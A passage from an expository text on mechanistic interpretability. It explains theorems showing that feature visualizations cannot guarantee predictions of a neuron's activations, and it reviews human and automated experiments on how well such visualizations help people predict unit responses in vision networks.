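A decoder has to make the same prediction for both functions at $x = 0.5$. If it predicts 0.3, it is wrong by 0.3 for $f_1$ and by 0.7 for $f_2$. If it predicts 0.5, it is wrong by 0.5 for both. Whatever it predicts, the two errors add up to at least the distance between the functions:

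$$|f_1(x) - g(x)| + |g(x) - f_2(x)| \ge |f_1(x) - f_2(x)|.$$

At $x = 0.5$ the distance is 1, so at least one of the errors is 0.5 or more.

Theorem 1 generalizes the example. For every decoder $D$ and every function $f$ in certain classes, there is a function $f'$ in the same class with the same visualization as $f$ for which

$$\lVert f' - D(\Phi(f')) \rVert_\infty \ge \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

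The proof starts from the visualization of $f$ and builds a pair of functions like $f_1$ and $f_2$ that fit it. One rises in the first half of the interval between the minimum and the maximum, and the other rises in the second half. If the maximum lies to the left of the minimum, we reverse the pair. The decoder must fail on one of the two, which we call $f'$. The bound equals the error that the midpoint rule guarantees, so studying the images can give a viewer no better guarantee than ignoring them.

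The same pair works for full-sized images. If $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ are different images, they differ in at least one pixel. Suppose that pixel is 0.2 in $x_{\min}$ and 0.8 in $x_{\max}$, and that two units apply $f_1$ and $f_2$ to it and ignore all the others. Both units return 0 for $x_{\min}$ and 1 for $x_{\max}$. But in an equal blend of the two images, the pixel is 0.5, so one unit returns 0 and the other returns 1.

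Theorem 2 is about the easier task of judging whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. At $x = 0.5$, $f_1$ is at its minimum and $f_2$ at its maximum, so a decoder that gives the same answer for both is wrong about one. Tossing a coin would be right half the time for each function, and no decoder can be right more often than that for both functions at this point.

### Removing the ties

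Both functions have flat stretches, which may make the example look like a trick. $f_1$ takes its lowest value everywhere from 0 to 0.5, so any of these points could count as the minimum, and the proof uses 0.2. If the search always returned the smallest $x$ among tied points, the visualization would show a maximum at 0.8 for $f_1$ and at 0.5 for $f_2$, and a viewer could tell the functions apart.

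We can remove the ties by tilting the flat stretches slightly. The functions below follow straight lines between the points in the table.

| $x$ | Tilted $f_1$ | Tilted $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Each function now has a single lowest point at 0.2 and a single highest point at 0.8, so the visualizations are the same under any tie-breaking rule. At $x = 0.5$ the functions differ by 0.98, so every decoder is wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them. A tilt of 0.001 would raise this minimum error to 0.499. Theorem 2 still holds for this pair, since 0.01 and 0.99 are on opposite sides of the midpoint.

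These tilted functions fall before they rise, so a viewer can rule them out if they know that the unit is monotonic, meaning that its activation only rises or only falls as the input grows. An increasing function without ties must have its minimum at input 0 and its maximum at input 1. One such function rises from 0 to 0.01 at the halfway point and then to 1. Another rises from 0 to 0.99 at the halfway point and then to 1, so the two also differ by 0.98 there.

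### Why knowing that the unit is a neural network doesn't help

An assumption about the unit helps only if it excludes at least one function in every such pair. Geirhos and colleagues prove both theorems for five classes of function, starting with the class of all functions from images to activations between 0 and 1. The original $f_1$ and $f_2$ belong to all five classes.

Both are piecewise affine, which means that they consist of straight pieces. They are also monotonic, since neither ever falls. (For images, an increasing function is one whose activation never drops when some pixels become brighter and none become darker.)

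They are also neural networks, and tiny ones. A neuron that replaces negative totals with zero computes something like $\max(0, x - 0.5)$, so two such neurons are enough for each function:

$$f_1(x) = \tfrac{10}{3}\bigl(\max(0, x - 0.5) - \max(0, x - 0.8)\bigr),$$

$$f_2(x) = \tfrac{10}{3}\bigl(\max(0, x - 0.2) - \max(0, x - 0.5)\bigr).$$

For the general case, Geirhos and colleagues rely on earlier proofs that a sufficiently large network can represent piecewise affine functions exactly.

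The fifth class consists of trained networks, in the sense of networks that achieve the lowest possible expected loss on some distribution of data. To produce $f_1$ by training, we can draw $x$ at random between 0 and 1 and label it 1 with probability $f_1(x)$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the probability of a 1 at some point is $p$ and the network outputs $q$. Its expected squared error is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

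which is smallest when $q = p$. A perfectly trained network therefore computes $f_1$. If we draw the labels using $f_2$ instead, it computes $f_2$. The proof covers a whole family of loss functions, called Bregman losses, for which the best prediction is the average label.

This recipe works for any network whose output lies between 0 and 1. So if we don't know the data, knowing that a network fits them perfectly doesn't rule out any of these networks. Someone who knew the data would know much more, since the labels in this example reveal the function. The result also applies better to output units than to hidden ones, because training doesn't usually give a hidden unit its own target.

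### What "No" means

Geirhos and colleagues summarize their results in a table with one row for each class of function and one column for each standard of prediction: exact, approximate, and closer to the maximum or minimum. For these five classes, every entry is "No". (They also cover stronger assumptions, such as convexity, a known limit on steepness, and affine functions, some of which do allow prediction.)

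Although the answer is "No", a decoder can still be right by luck, so no theorem could show that viewers always predict badly. A decoder that returns $f_1$ whenever it receives our example's visualization is perfectly accurate for $f_1$. Even the midpoint rule is exactly right for $f_1$ at $x = 0.65$.

"No" means that for every decoder and nearly every function $f$, the same class contains another function $f'$ that has the same visualization but that the decoder gets wrong. The exceptions include constant functions, whose minimum and maximum are equal. This result is much stronger than finding one unit that nobody can predict, because it applies to nearly every visualization a viewer might see. Even a viewer who predicts the unit correctly cannot tell from the visualization whether it is $f$ or $f'$.

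"Yes" means that a single decoder correctly predicts every function in the class on every input, which is a much stronger claim than the absence of a "No".

Geirhos and colleagues compare their result to the "no free lunch" idea, that a method which does well in some cases must do badly in others. They add that a viewer who beats chance on one unit would do worse than chance on another. This is easy to show for unrestricted functions, though Theorem 2 doesn't prove it, since the theorem guarantees only one wrong answer. Suppose a viewer correctly judges whether the activation is high or low for 80 out of 100 new images. A second unit could have the same visualization but reversed activations on those images, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1. The viewer would give the same answers and get only 20 right.

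So a viewer who predicts well is relying on something besides the picture. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses no-free-lunch results to argue for a similar view of explanations in general. According to the paper, no amount of data could "speak for itself", because people bring theory to every stage of interpreting a network, from choosing the problem to naming what they find.

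### Adding more examples

Showing several top-activating examples instead of one doesn't remove the problem. Geirhos and colleagues say that they could extend their theorems to this case, because two simple functions can share the same five or ten highest points and still behave very differently close to them. They don't write out a proof, but the argument from the two errors carries over directly, because it only requires that two functions share the same $\Phi(f)$, whatever $\Phi(f)$ contains.

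Suppose a unit returns 0 at $x = 0.2$, 0.90 at 0.6, 0.95 at 0.7 and 1 at 0.8, and that these are its lowest point and its three top examples from some dataset. At $x = 0.65$, halfway between two of the top examples, a function that joins the points with straight lines returns 0.925. Another function passes through the same four points but drops to 0.05 there. Any decoder given only these points is wrong by at least 0.43 for one of the two functions. The 30 images in the monkey study also leave responses to other images undetermined, which is a good reason to treat the language model's answer as a hypothesis.

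*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) attributes many of the problems with top-activating examples to their revealing correlations, not causes. Editing an image, as MAIA does, can separate correlations from causes, but the edited image only adds the unit's activation on one more input. If erasing the bird from one photograph leaves the activation unchanged, we still need to assume that the unit treats other photographs similarly before we conclude that birds don't matter in them.

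Statisticians call a quantity unidentifiable when different values of it would produce the same data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research generally has this problem, since explanations that fit the observed data equally well can differ without limit on new data. It acknowledges that identifiability is so far only an analogy, because researchers haven't formally stated interpretability as a problem of statistical inference. For feature visualization, the definitions of a visualization, a decoder and an error provide much of that formal statement.

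The problem can also occur when researchers know everything about a network's behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes experiments on small trained networks in which many incompatible explanations satisfied strict causal criteria. The explanations agreed on each network's outputs but attributed different algorithms to it, or placed the same algorithm in different parts of it. For $f_1$ and $f_2$, the outputs are also in doubt.

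### Is the failure confined to a few inputs?

Under Theorem 1, a decoder fails if it is badly wrong on even one input. This standard is arguably too harsh, since a viewer who predicts a unit correctly on all but a few strange images understands it quite well.

Geirhos and colleagues reply that they could prove the same results for average errors, because the different ways of measuring an error are equivalent up to a constant. This equivalence holds for lists of numbers of a fixed length, but not for functions. For example, a triangular spike with a maximum of 1 and a width of 0.001 has an average of only 0.0005 over the interval from 0 to 1, and a narrower spike of the same height has an even smaller average. So a result about average errors needs a separate argument.

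In our example, the average distance between $f_1$ and $f_2$ over all values of $x$ is 0.3, so every decoder has an average error of at least 0.15 for one of them. If we don't require the functions to be monotonic, we can find a much worse pair. Let one function be 0 everywhere except for a narrow spike that reaches 1 at $x = 0.8$, and let the other be 1 everywhere except for a narrow dip to 0 at $x = 0.2$. They have the same visualization but differ by 1 almost everywhere, so every decoder has an average error of nearly 0.5 or more for one of them. Both functions are piecewise affine, and small networks can compute them.

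The argument still holds if we only care how a unit responds to photographs, and not to static. For any finite collection of photographs that doesn't include $x_{\min}$ or $x_{\max}$, we can make the spike around $x_{\max}$ and the dip around $x_{\min}$ narrow enough that no photograph falls within either. One unit then returns 0 for every photograph and the other returns 1. On each photograph, a decoder's errors for the two units add up to at least 1, so its average error over the collection is at least 0.5 for at least one of the units.

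A researcher could easily detect these two units by running a few photographs through the network. But this test uses information that isn't in the visualization, and it rules out only those two functions. Other functions could match the activations on the tested photographs and differ on the rest.

### How often would such functions occur?

The more serious objection is that nobody chooses a network's units to mislead the viewer. Engineers usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in many small steps, each based on a small batch of data. If SGD rarely produced a unit like $f'$, viewers would rarely be wrong.

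Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, not convoluted ones that SGD would never learn. They add that each counterexample extends to a large family, so the theorems don't depend on one unlikely function. But they accept that the training data could make these functions more or less common, and they leave open how common the functions are. Answering that would require knowing which functions SGD tends to produce from realistic data, which would settle some very large open problems in the theory of learning.

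The first reply shows that a network can compute such functions, since two neurons are enough. It is weaker evidence about how often trained units resemble them, because a function that is simple for one pixel may be rare among units that receive 154,587 numbers. The GoogLeNet unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars is better evidence that training can produce a unit with responses that one picture wouldn't reveal, but one example isn't enough to show how common such units are.

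Suppose that 95 percent of trained units with a certain visualization behave like $f_1$ and 5 percent behave like $f_2$. A viewer who always predicts $f_1$ would be right 95 percent of the time. The theorems would still be true, because they require only that units like the other 5 percent could exist. But the viewer could learn the 95 percent figure only by studying trained units in some other way, and relying on it means making an assumption about the unit. The theorems are therefore compatible with feature visualizations being useful in practice, but they rule out the claim that the picture alone guarantees this.

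*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) cites Geirhos and colleagues among several studies of the weaknesses of feature visualization, but it emphasizes criticism from experiments on people. Unlike the theorems, such experiments can show how well viewers do on the units that training produces.

### Guarantees from random samples

We can guarantee something about a unit without assuming anything about its function if we measure its activation at random inputs. In our example, the highest and lowest points cannot distinguish $f_1$ from $f_2$, but ten random measurements usually can. The function $f_1$ exceeds one half when $x$ is above 0.65, and $f_2$ exceeds it when $x$ is above 0.35, so they fall on opposite sides of one half for 30 percent of inputs. The chance that ten random inputs all miss this region is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3 percent.

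Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general result of this kind. They consider a researcher who has a finite list of concepts and chooses the one that best matches a neuron on a set of images. If the images are independent random draws from some distribution, the match between each concept and the neuron in the sample will probably be close to the match in the whole distribution. For accuracy, the share of images on which the concept and the neuron agree, the difference is at most

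$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for every concept at once, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $|C|$ is the number of concepts and $n$ is the number of images. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, $r$ is about 0.023. The accuracy of the chosen concept is then within $2r$, or 4.6 percentage points, of the accuracy of the best concept on the list.

The calculation for random samples in the previous section required us to choose a description before drawing the photographs. This theorem also applies when a researcher uses the same photographs to choose the description, but the margin is wider. For IoU, only the photographs that activate the neuron or contain the concept count towards the sample size. If there are 500 of these among the 10,000, the margin grows from 0.023 to about 0.10. The margin can therefore be wide for rare concepts, which may appear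 in only a handful of photographs.

The result holds for any neuron, but it doesn't contradict Theorem 1. Yan and colleagues guarantee average agreement on images drawn from the same distribution, and the researcher sees activations from across that distribution. Geirhos and colleagues require accuracy on every input from a viewer who sees only the extremes. The newer theorem also doesn't guarantee a good description. The best concept on the list may still match the neuron poorly, and a concept that matches well on average may be wrong about brick walls.

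### What a real search adds and loses

Assuming a perfect search leaves out evidence that a real search produces, even though the assumption seems to favor the viewer. Suppose we start gradient ascent at $x = 0.5$ on the tilted versions of $f_1$ and $f_2$. Both searches end at 0.8 with an activation of 1, but the first starts from an activation of 0.01 and the second from 0.99, so a researcher who recorded the search could tell the functions apart. Repeated searches can also provide evidence. Erhan and colleagues used them to conclude that their units probably had a single peak. The theorems apply to a viewer who sees only the final images and their activations.

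In other ways, a real search gives the viewer less. Bladon and Bent found that even searches with identical random seeds took different paths, because the low-precision arithmetic on their graphics processor was not exactly repeatable. The images for the face region still looked like faces, but the exact image varied between searches.

The midpoint rule's error bound also fails if the search misses the true maximum. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, but the search finds a maximum of only 0.6. The rule then predicts 0.3 for every image, with a calculated error of at most 0.3, but its error at the true maximum is 0.7. Even the small guarantee in Proposition 1 therefore requires an exact search.

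### Must understanding allow prediction?

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that "understand" and "explain" are vague terms, and that not everyone will accept a definition based on prediction. For example, a researcher may only want an idea to test. The theorems don't count against using feature visualization for that purpose, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for exploring a network rather than for confirming a hypothesis.

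A short explanation can't be expected to predict a unit's activations exactly. Rao measures the complexity of a function by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it (its Kolmogorov complexity). He proves that an explanation much simpler than the model it describes must be wrong on some inputs, even if the person writing it knows the model perfectly. On this view, a person can understand a unit well and still predict some of its activations wrongly.

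The weakest standard of prediction largely avoids this difficulty, because a short description can answer a yes-or-no question without giving exact activations. For $f_1$, "high when the brightness is above 0.65" places every input on the correct side of the midpoint. For $f_2$, the correct threshold is 0.35. The two descriptions are equally short, and a viewer who has seen only the highest and lowest points has no basis for choosing between them.

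## Tests on people and inside the network

The theorems do not show how well people do on the units that training produces. Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximization in 2009, but more than ten years passed before anyone measured whether the pictures help people predict how a hidden unit will respond. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) believed their experiment in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* was the first to measure this.

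### Choosing between two photographs

Each trial concerned one convolutional channel of GoogLeNet. One side of the screen showed nine reference images that excited the channel strongly, and the other side showed nine that excited it least. Between them were two ImageNet photographs, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom. The participant had to choose the one that excited the channel more strongly. Random guessing would be right half the time.

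In some trials the reference images were feature visualizations made with the method of Olah and colleagues. In others they were photographs, which the researchers included as a simple baseline. The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82 percent of the time with visualizations, 92 percent with photographs, and close to chance without reference images. When they answered correctly, they were more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster.

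Guessing alone gives a score of 50 percent, so a score of 82 percent overstates how often someone knew the answer. Someone who knew it in 64 percent of the trials and guessed in the rest would score 82 percent, and someone who knew it in 84 percent would score 92 percent.

A second experiment, with 23 participants, repeated the comparison. Participants again did well with photographs, at 91 percent, but scored only 72 percent with visualizations, ten points lower than before. Their scores fell to 73 percent with photographs and 64 percent with visualizations when they saw only one strongly exciting image, which is how publications often present a unit.

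People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Participants also did not do significantly better on channels chosen for their clear visualizations than on randomly chosen ones. This weakens the suspicion that researchers publish only the pictures that happen to work, though an experiment of this size could miss a modest difference.

Photographs may seem to have an unfair advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images. They add that supporters of feature visualization had seen its independence from real photographs as a strength, because it was supposed to isolate what a unit responds to. This advantage may well explain why photographs worked better, but it doesn't make the visualizations any more useful for understanding responses to photographs.

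### Covering part of a photograph

The supposed advantage of synthesized images needed its own test. If they show more clearly than photographs whether a unit responds to the bird or the branch, people who have seen them should be better at predicting how the unit's response changes when someone covers the bird.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, turned this into an experiment. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit of GoogLeNet and made two versions, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered in a uniform colour. They placed the square where it left the activation highest in one version and lowest in the other. Participants saw both versions and chose the one that excited the unit more. For a unit that responds to birds, the right choice would be the version in which the bird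 is still visible.

The researchers recruited 323 people online and kept the data from those who passed attention checks, 50 in each of five groups. One group saw nine feature visualizations, another saw nine photographs, and a third saw a mixture of the two. A fourth saw photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, and the last group saw no reference images.

| Task | No references | Feature visualizations | Photographs |
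|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs (first experiment) | about 50% | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Choose between two covered versions | 60 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% | 66 to 67% |

The mixed and blurred images gave almost the same results as plain photographs. (The figure for visualizations is 68 percent in the paper's abstract and 67 percent in its results section.) The two lead researchers also answered every trial themselves, as an upper limit on what motivated experts could do. Their accuracy hardly depended on the kind of reference image either.

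Participants without references beat chance because they could guess sensibly. Many units respond to the main object in a photograph, for instance, so it is a good bet to choose the version that leaves the object visible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore recommends judging an explanation by how much it improves on having none. The review, published in 2026, calls the improvement explanation utility:

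$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation}).$$

By this measure, visualizations added about 32 percentage points in the first task but only 8 in the second. The 8-point gain is probably real, since the margins of error do not overlap. But visualizations had no significant advantage over photographs in the one task designed to reveal it. Geirhos and colleagues later cited both studies as showing that photographs are more helpful, which is true only of the first study. The second study found that both helped slightly, and by about the same amount.

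### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

Networks larger than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014, might have units that are easier to understand, since they have more room to give each feature its own unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using the two-photograph task to compare nine networks, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two of the nine had learned from 400 million images instead of ImageNet's roughly one million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those passed the quality checks.

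With photographs as references, people scored around 80 percent for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most modern ones, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, were somewhat harder. Photographs helped more than visualizations for every network on which the researchers tried both. They made no visualizations for the vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted way to do so.

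The low scores for visualizations may partly reflect how the researchers made them. Earlier researchers had tuned the search settings mostly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel adjusted two important settings automatically for each unit but left other choices unchanged, so more tuning for ResNet-50 might have improved its visualizations. The scores for photographs don't depend on such tuning, but they show the same lack of progress.

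For two of the networks, the researchers then made the task slightly harder by drawing the two test photographs from the 99th percentile instead of the extreme ends of each unit's range. In a collection the size of ImageNet's training set (1,281,167 photographs), only about 12,800 would excite the unit more than a photograph at the 99th percentile. Yet accuracy with visualizations fell close to chance. Accuracy with photographs also fell sharply, and it fell further at the 95th percentile.

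This is the most damaging result for feature visualization as a way to predict activations. It involves trained units and ordinary photographs, so contrived functions or television static can't explain it. The researchers found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of strong ones. Such a cluster would have suggested that the unit responds to something else at the 99th percentile, which would make the references irrelevant.

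But the harder task differs slightly from the weakest standard in the theorems, which is to tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10 and its 99th percentile is 4. Both photographs in the harder task could then be closer to the minimum, and a participant would have to tell a weak response from a weaker one. A participant who fails at this might still recognize what excites the unit strongly.

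Scores also varied a good deal between units in the same network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel suspected that a unit would be easier to interpret if it responded to one small region of an image or was rarely active, but neither property predicted the scores. Geirhos and colleagues later found a modest correlation between the scores and how close to linear a unit is. Scores on the easy task also didn't predict which units would still score well on the harder one.

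### Replacing the participant with a program

Human experiments are slow and expensive. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participant with DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people.

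For each of the two test photographs $q$, the program calculates its average similarity to the strongly exciting references, $E^+$, and subtracts its average similarity to the weakly exciting ones, $E^-$:

$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-).$$

If the strongly exciting photograph has a $\Delta$ of 0.3 and the other has $-0.1$, the program picks the right one. Another formula converts the gap of 0.4 into a probability of choosing correctly, and the average probability over 20 such trials is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score. The researchers calibrated that formula with the human data for only 5 percent of the units.

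The score correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy across individual units. Because human answers vary randomly, even a perfect predictor would have reached only about 0.82. The researchers also used the score to predict which units people would find easy or hard before testing them. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they selected the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and gave them to 236 new participants. People found the high-scoring units easier than randomly chosen ones and the low-scoring units harder.

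These results used photographs as the references. They made it possible to compare more than 70 million units in 835 networks, and more accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units. But the score has the same weakness as the easy task, because its test photographs also come from the extremes.

DreamSim's success also suggests that people may well be matching pictures in these experiments. DreamSim only compares images, and it does well when the images at the top of a unit's range look like one another and unlike those at the bottom. People find the same units easy and hard as DreamSim does. If they are matching pictures, their decoder, in the terms used for the theorems, would be the rule that images resembling the maximum excite the unit and images resembling the minimum do not.

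### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have also used the same task to compare newer visualization methods with older ones. *Sparks of Explainability* describes an experiment in which 174 people tried it on three networks. Some saw MACO's images, some saw images from Olah and colleagues' older method, and some saw none. People who saw MACO's images had significantly better odds of choosing correctly than those who saw images from the older method.

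Görgün and colleagues conclude from their own tests, which included people, that VITAL's pictures describe a unit more accurately than those of earlier methods. But VITAL builds its pictures of a hidden unit to match the image patches that excite the unit most, so the pictures should resemble those patches. People may therefore read the pictures easily but be unable to predict how the unit responds to anything else.

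Recent work has largely moved from single neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a more demanding test, which began with 21 participants. They looked at five photographs that strongly excited a feature and worked out what it responded to. They then rated its activation as low, medium or high in each of 16 patches of ten further photographs. This is closer to predicting a range of activations than choosing between two extremes is. But five of the ten photographs were again top examples, and the study covered only two features, one for bare branches and one for water. Participants still took 25 minutes on average, so testing thousands of units this way would be hard.

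Most large evaluations now use automated judges. For language models, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) identifies two dominant systems, one from Bills and colleagues and the other, Delphi, from the research group EleutherAI. Delphi asks a language model to judge which texts a description fits rather than predict an activation for every token, and costs about 150 times less. For vision models, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes automatic measures of how clearly a set of examples shares a theme and whether it contains several, and compares these measures with people's judgements. As with the ratings of BERT's neurons, a clear theme does not necessarily predict how a unit responds to other inputs.

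### How people can beat chance if the theorems are true

Geirhos and colleagues address the apparent conflict between these scores and their own results. Theorem 2 shows that no decoder can always judge correctly, for every function in a broad class, whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. A person who is right 82 percent of the time on selected photographs and a sample of trained units falls far short of that guarantee. The theorem allows a person to do well on a particular unit because their way of guessing happens to suit it.

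The matching rule seems to suit many trained units, at least near the top of their range. Suppose a visualization shows black spots on white, and the test photographs are a Dalmatian and an empty beach. Nearly everyone would choose the Dalmatian, which is right for the spot-detecting unit described earlier but wrong for some other function with the same visualization. Only experiments like these can show how often the rule works on trained units.

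The choice of test photographs also helps participants. In the easy task they never have to judge the dominoes or the Dalmatian in a coat, so someone who mistakes the spot detector for a Dalmatian detector could still get a perfect score. Borowski and colleagues chose extreme photographs to measure the best performance people could achieve. They warned that the result might not hold for less extreme ones, and the experiment with the 99th percentile later confirmed this.

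Geirhos and colleagues know of no way to tell in advance which units a viewer's guesses will suit, and they leave open whether someone could develop a rigorous method for doing so. The Machine Interpretability Score is a partial answer, since it identified easy and hard units before anyone tested them. But calculating it requires the unit's activations on a large set of photographs, which is much more information than the visualization contains.

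The experiments do support a conclusion about units beyond those tested. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel chose units at random from the layers they studied, so their averages should roughly hold for the other units in those layers. If people score 80 percent on the sample, a viewer with photographs as references can expect to be right about 80 percent of the time on new units in the same easy task. Random samples of images provide the same kind of statistical guarantee, but here the researchers sampled units as well. The guarantee applies to a population of units in a particular network and gives little information about any single unit.

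### Comparing activations layer by layer

A visualization might let people make good predictions and still mislead them about how the network works. For example, the unrecognizable image that CaffeNet classified as a bell pepper may excite the right unit through earlier units quite different from those that photos of bell peppers excite.

Geirhos and colleagues had found that one can build networks whose visualizations are unrelated to their behaviour on real images, and they asked whether ordinary networks have a similar problem. They reasoned that different photographs of cats should excite many of the same units in the middle of a network, such as those for paws or whiskers. If a visualization of the "cat" output explains how the network recognizes cats, it should excite those units too.

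They ran this test on Inception-V1. They chose units in the last layer because each of these has a known category. They randomly selected ten of these units and made ten visualizations of each using Olah and colleagues' method. They also collected photographs of the ten categories, leaving out any that the network misclassified.

To compare two images in a given layer, they ranked the layer's activations from lowest to highest for each image and calculated the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's rank correlation). It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. They did this for three kinds of pair: two photographs from the same category, two photographs from different categories, and a photograph with a visualization of its own category. If $r_{\text{same}}$, $r_{\text{diff}}$ and $r_{\text{vis}}$ are the average correlations for these pairs, the scaled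 similarity of the visualizations is

$$\frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

For example, suppose that in some layer the average correlation is 0.6 between two cat photographs, 0.2 between a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph, and 0.3 between a cat photograph and a cat visualization. The scaled similarity is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.6 − 0.2), or 0.25. A score of 1 would mean that the visualization resembles cat photographs as closely as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 that it resembles them no more than an aeroplane photograph does.

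The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in the early layers, which respond to simple patterns. But the low scores continued into layers that Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images. They hold to this despite the rise in the last third, because similar activations in a late layer could still result from different activations in earlier layers.

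The rank correlation was too slow to calculate in full. The largest layer contains 802,816 values, and the researchers estimate that comparing every pair of ImageNet validation photographs from different categories in all 138 layers and sub-layers would take about 1,800 years. Even with ten categories, they calculated the rank correlation for only a fraction of the pairs. They were able to calculate cosine similarity for every pair and got the same result, so the sampling is unlikely to explain it.

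Two features of the method could make the visualizations look worse than they are. First, each channel returns a value for every position, so the comparison depends on where a feature appears as well as whether it appears. ImageNet photographs often have one object near the centre, whereas visualizations tend to scatter fragments over the whole image, so a visualization could excite the right channels in the wrong places. Second, in layers that hardly distinguish between categories, a small change in $r_{\text{vis}}$ moves the score a lot. If $r_{\text{same}}$ is 0.22 and $r_{\text{diff}}$ is 0.20, a change of 0.01 in $r_{\text{vis}}$ moves the score by 0.5. The researchers excluded layers where $r_{\text{same}}$ and $r_{\text{diff}}$ differed by less than 0.01 and smoothed the curve, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

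### Controls with other photographs

An anonymous reviewer suggested a simpler explanation. Inception-V1 learned from photographs, and visualizations are unlike any of its training images. Any unfamiliar image might produce unusual activations, in which case the test would show only that visualizations are unusual images.

Geirhos and colleagues repeated the analysis with two more datasets. ImageNet-V2 has the same categories as ImageNet but new photographs, which lower the accuracy of standard networks by roughly 10 to 15 percent. NINCO is further from the training data because it contains no ImageNet categories. The researchers recalculated $r_{\text{same}}$ and $r_{\text{diff}}$ from each dataset and compared the visualizations' original correlations with these new values.

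The activations for two NINCO photographs from the same category had much more in common than those for a visualization and a photograph of its own category, except in the last few layers. The result for ImageNet-V2 was similar. So unfamiliarity alone isn't enough to disrupt the activations, and the ordinary differences between collections of photographs can't explain the low scores.

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that visualizations may simply be much further from ImageNet than NINCO is. Both control datasets consist of natural images, so they don't establish how cartoons or pencil sketches would score. If a clear drawing of a cat also scored close to 0, a low score would be a poor reason to reject a picture as an explanation, because people would still learn something true from the drawing.

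### How far the result extends

The test covered one network, one visualization method and ten units in the last layer, and Geirhos and colleagues say that other networks might give different results. It can't easily extend to hidden units in the middle of the network, because they have no category from which to choose the photographs for comparison. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the result may explain why photographs helped people more than visualizations did, but this explanation is limited because Borowski and colleagues had tested hidden units.

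An unreliable visualization could pass the test. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. Suppose one unit responds only to grass, and its visualization is a realistic picture of a cow on grass. The picture would pass because it would activate much the same units as the photographs do, but a viewer would probably conclude that the unit detects cows.

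Geirhos and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new visualization method run the test. The evaluations of MACO, VITAL and EnergyDPS described earlier instead measured mainly how readable and realistic the images are and how strongly they excite the unit. More realistic images might well do better on the test, but realism alone doesn't ensure that an image excites the same units as photographs of the intended category.

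VITAL is hard to test fairly because it already adjusts its images to match the activations of real photographs in several layers. A high score in those layers would mainly show that the adjustment had worked, so a fair test would have to use other layers. A high score isn't certain even in the matched layers, because VITAL sorts each channel's activations before comparing them and so ignores where they occur, whereas the test by Geirhos and colleagues compares them position by position. Zhou and colleagues used EnergyDPS to visualize features that have no known category, so a tester would first have to decide which photographs the images should resemble.

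## Which added assumptions make prediction possible

A viewer who can assume enough about a unit may be able to predict the rest of its behavior from its highest and lowest points. Geirhos and colleagues examine several strong assumptions in an appendix, and most help less than one might expect.

### Convex functions

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A first-layer neuron is convex because it stays at zero and then rises in a straight line. Deeper units usually aren't, since they can subtract one convex function from another.

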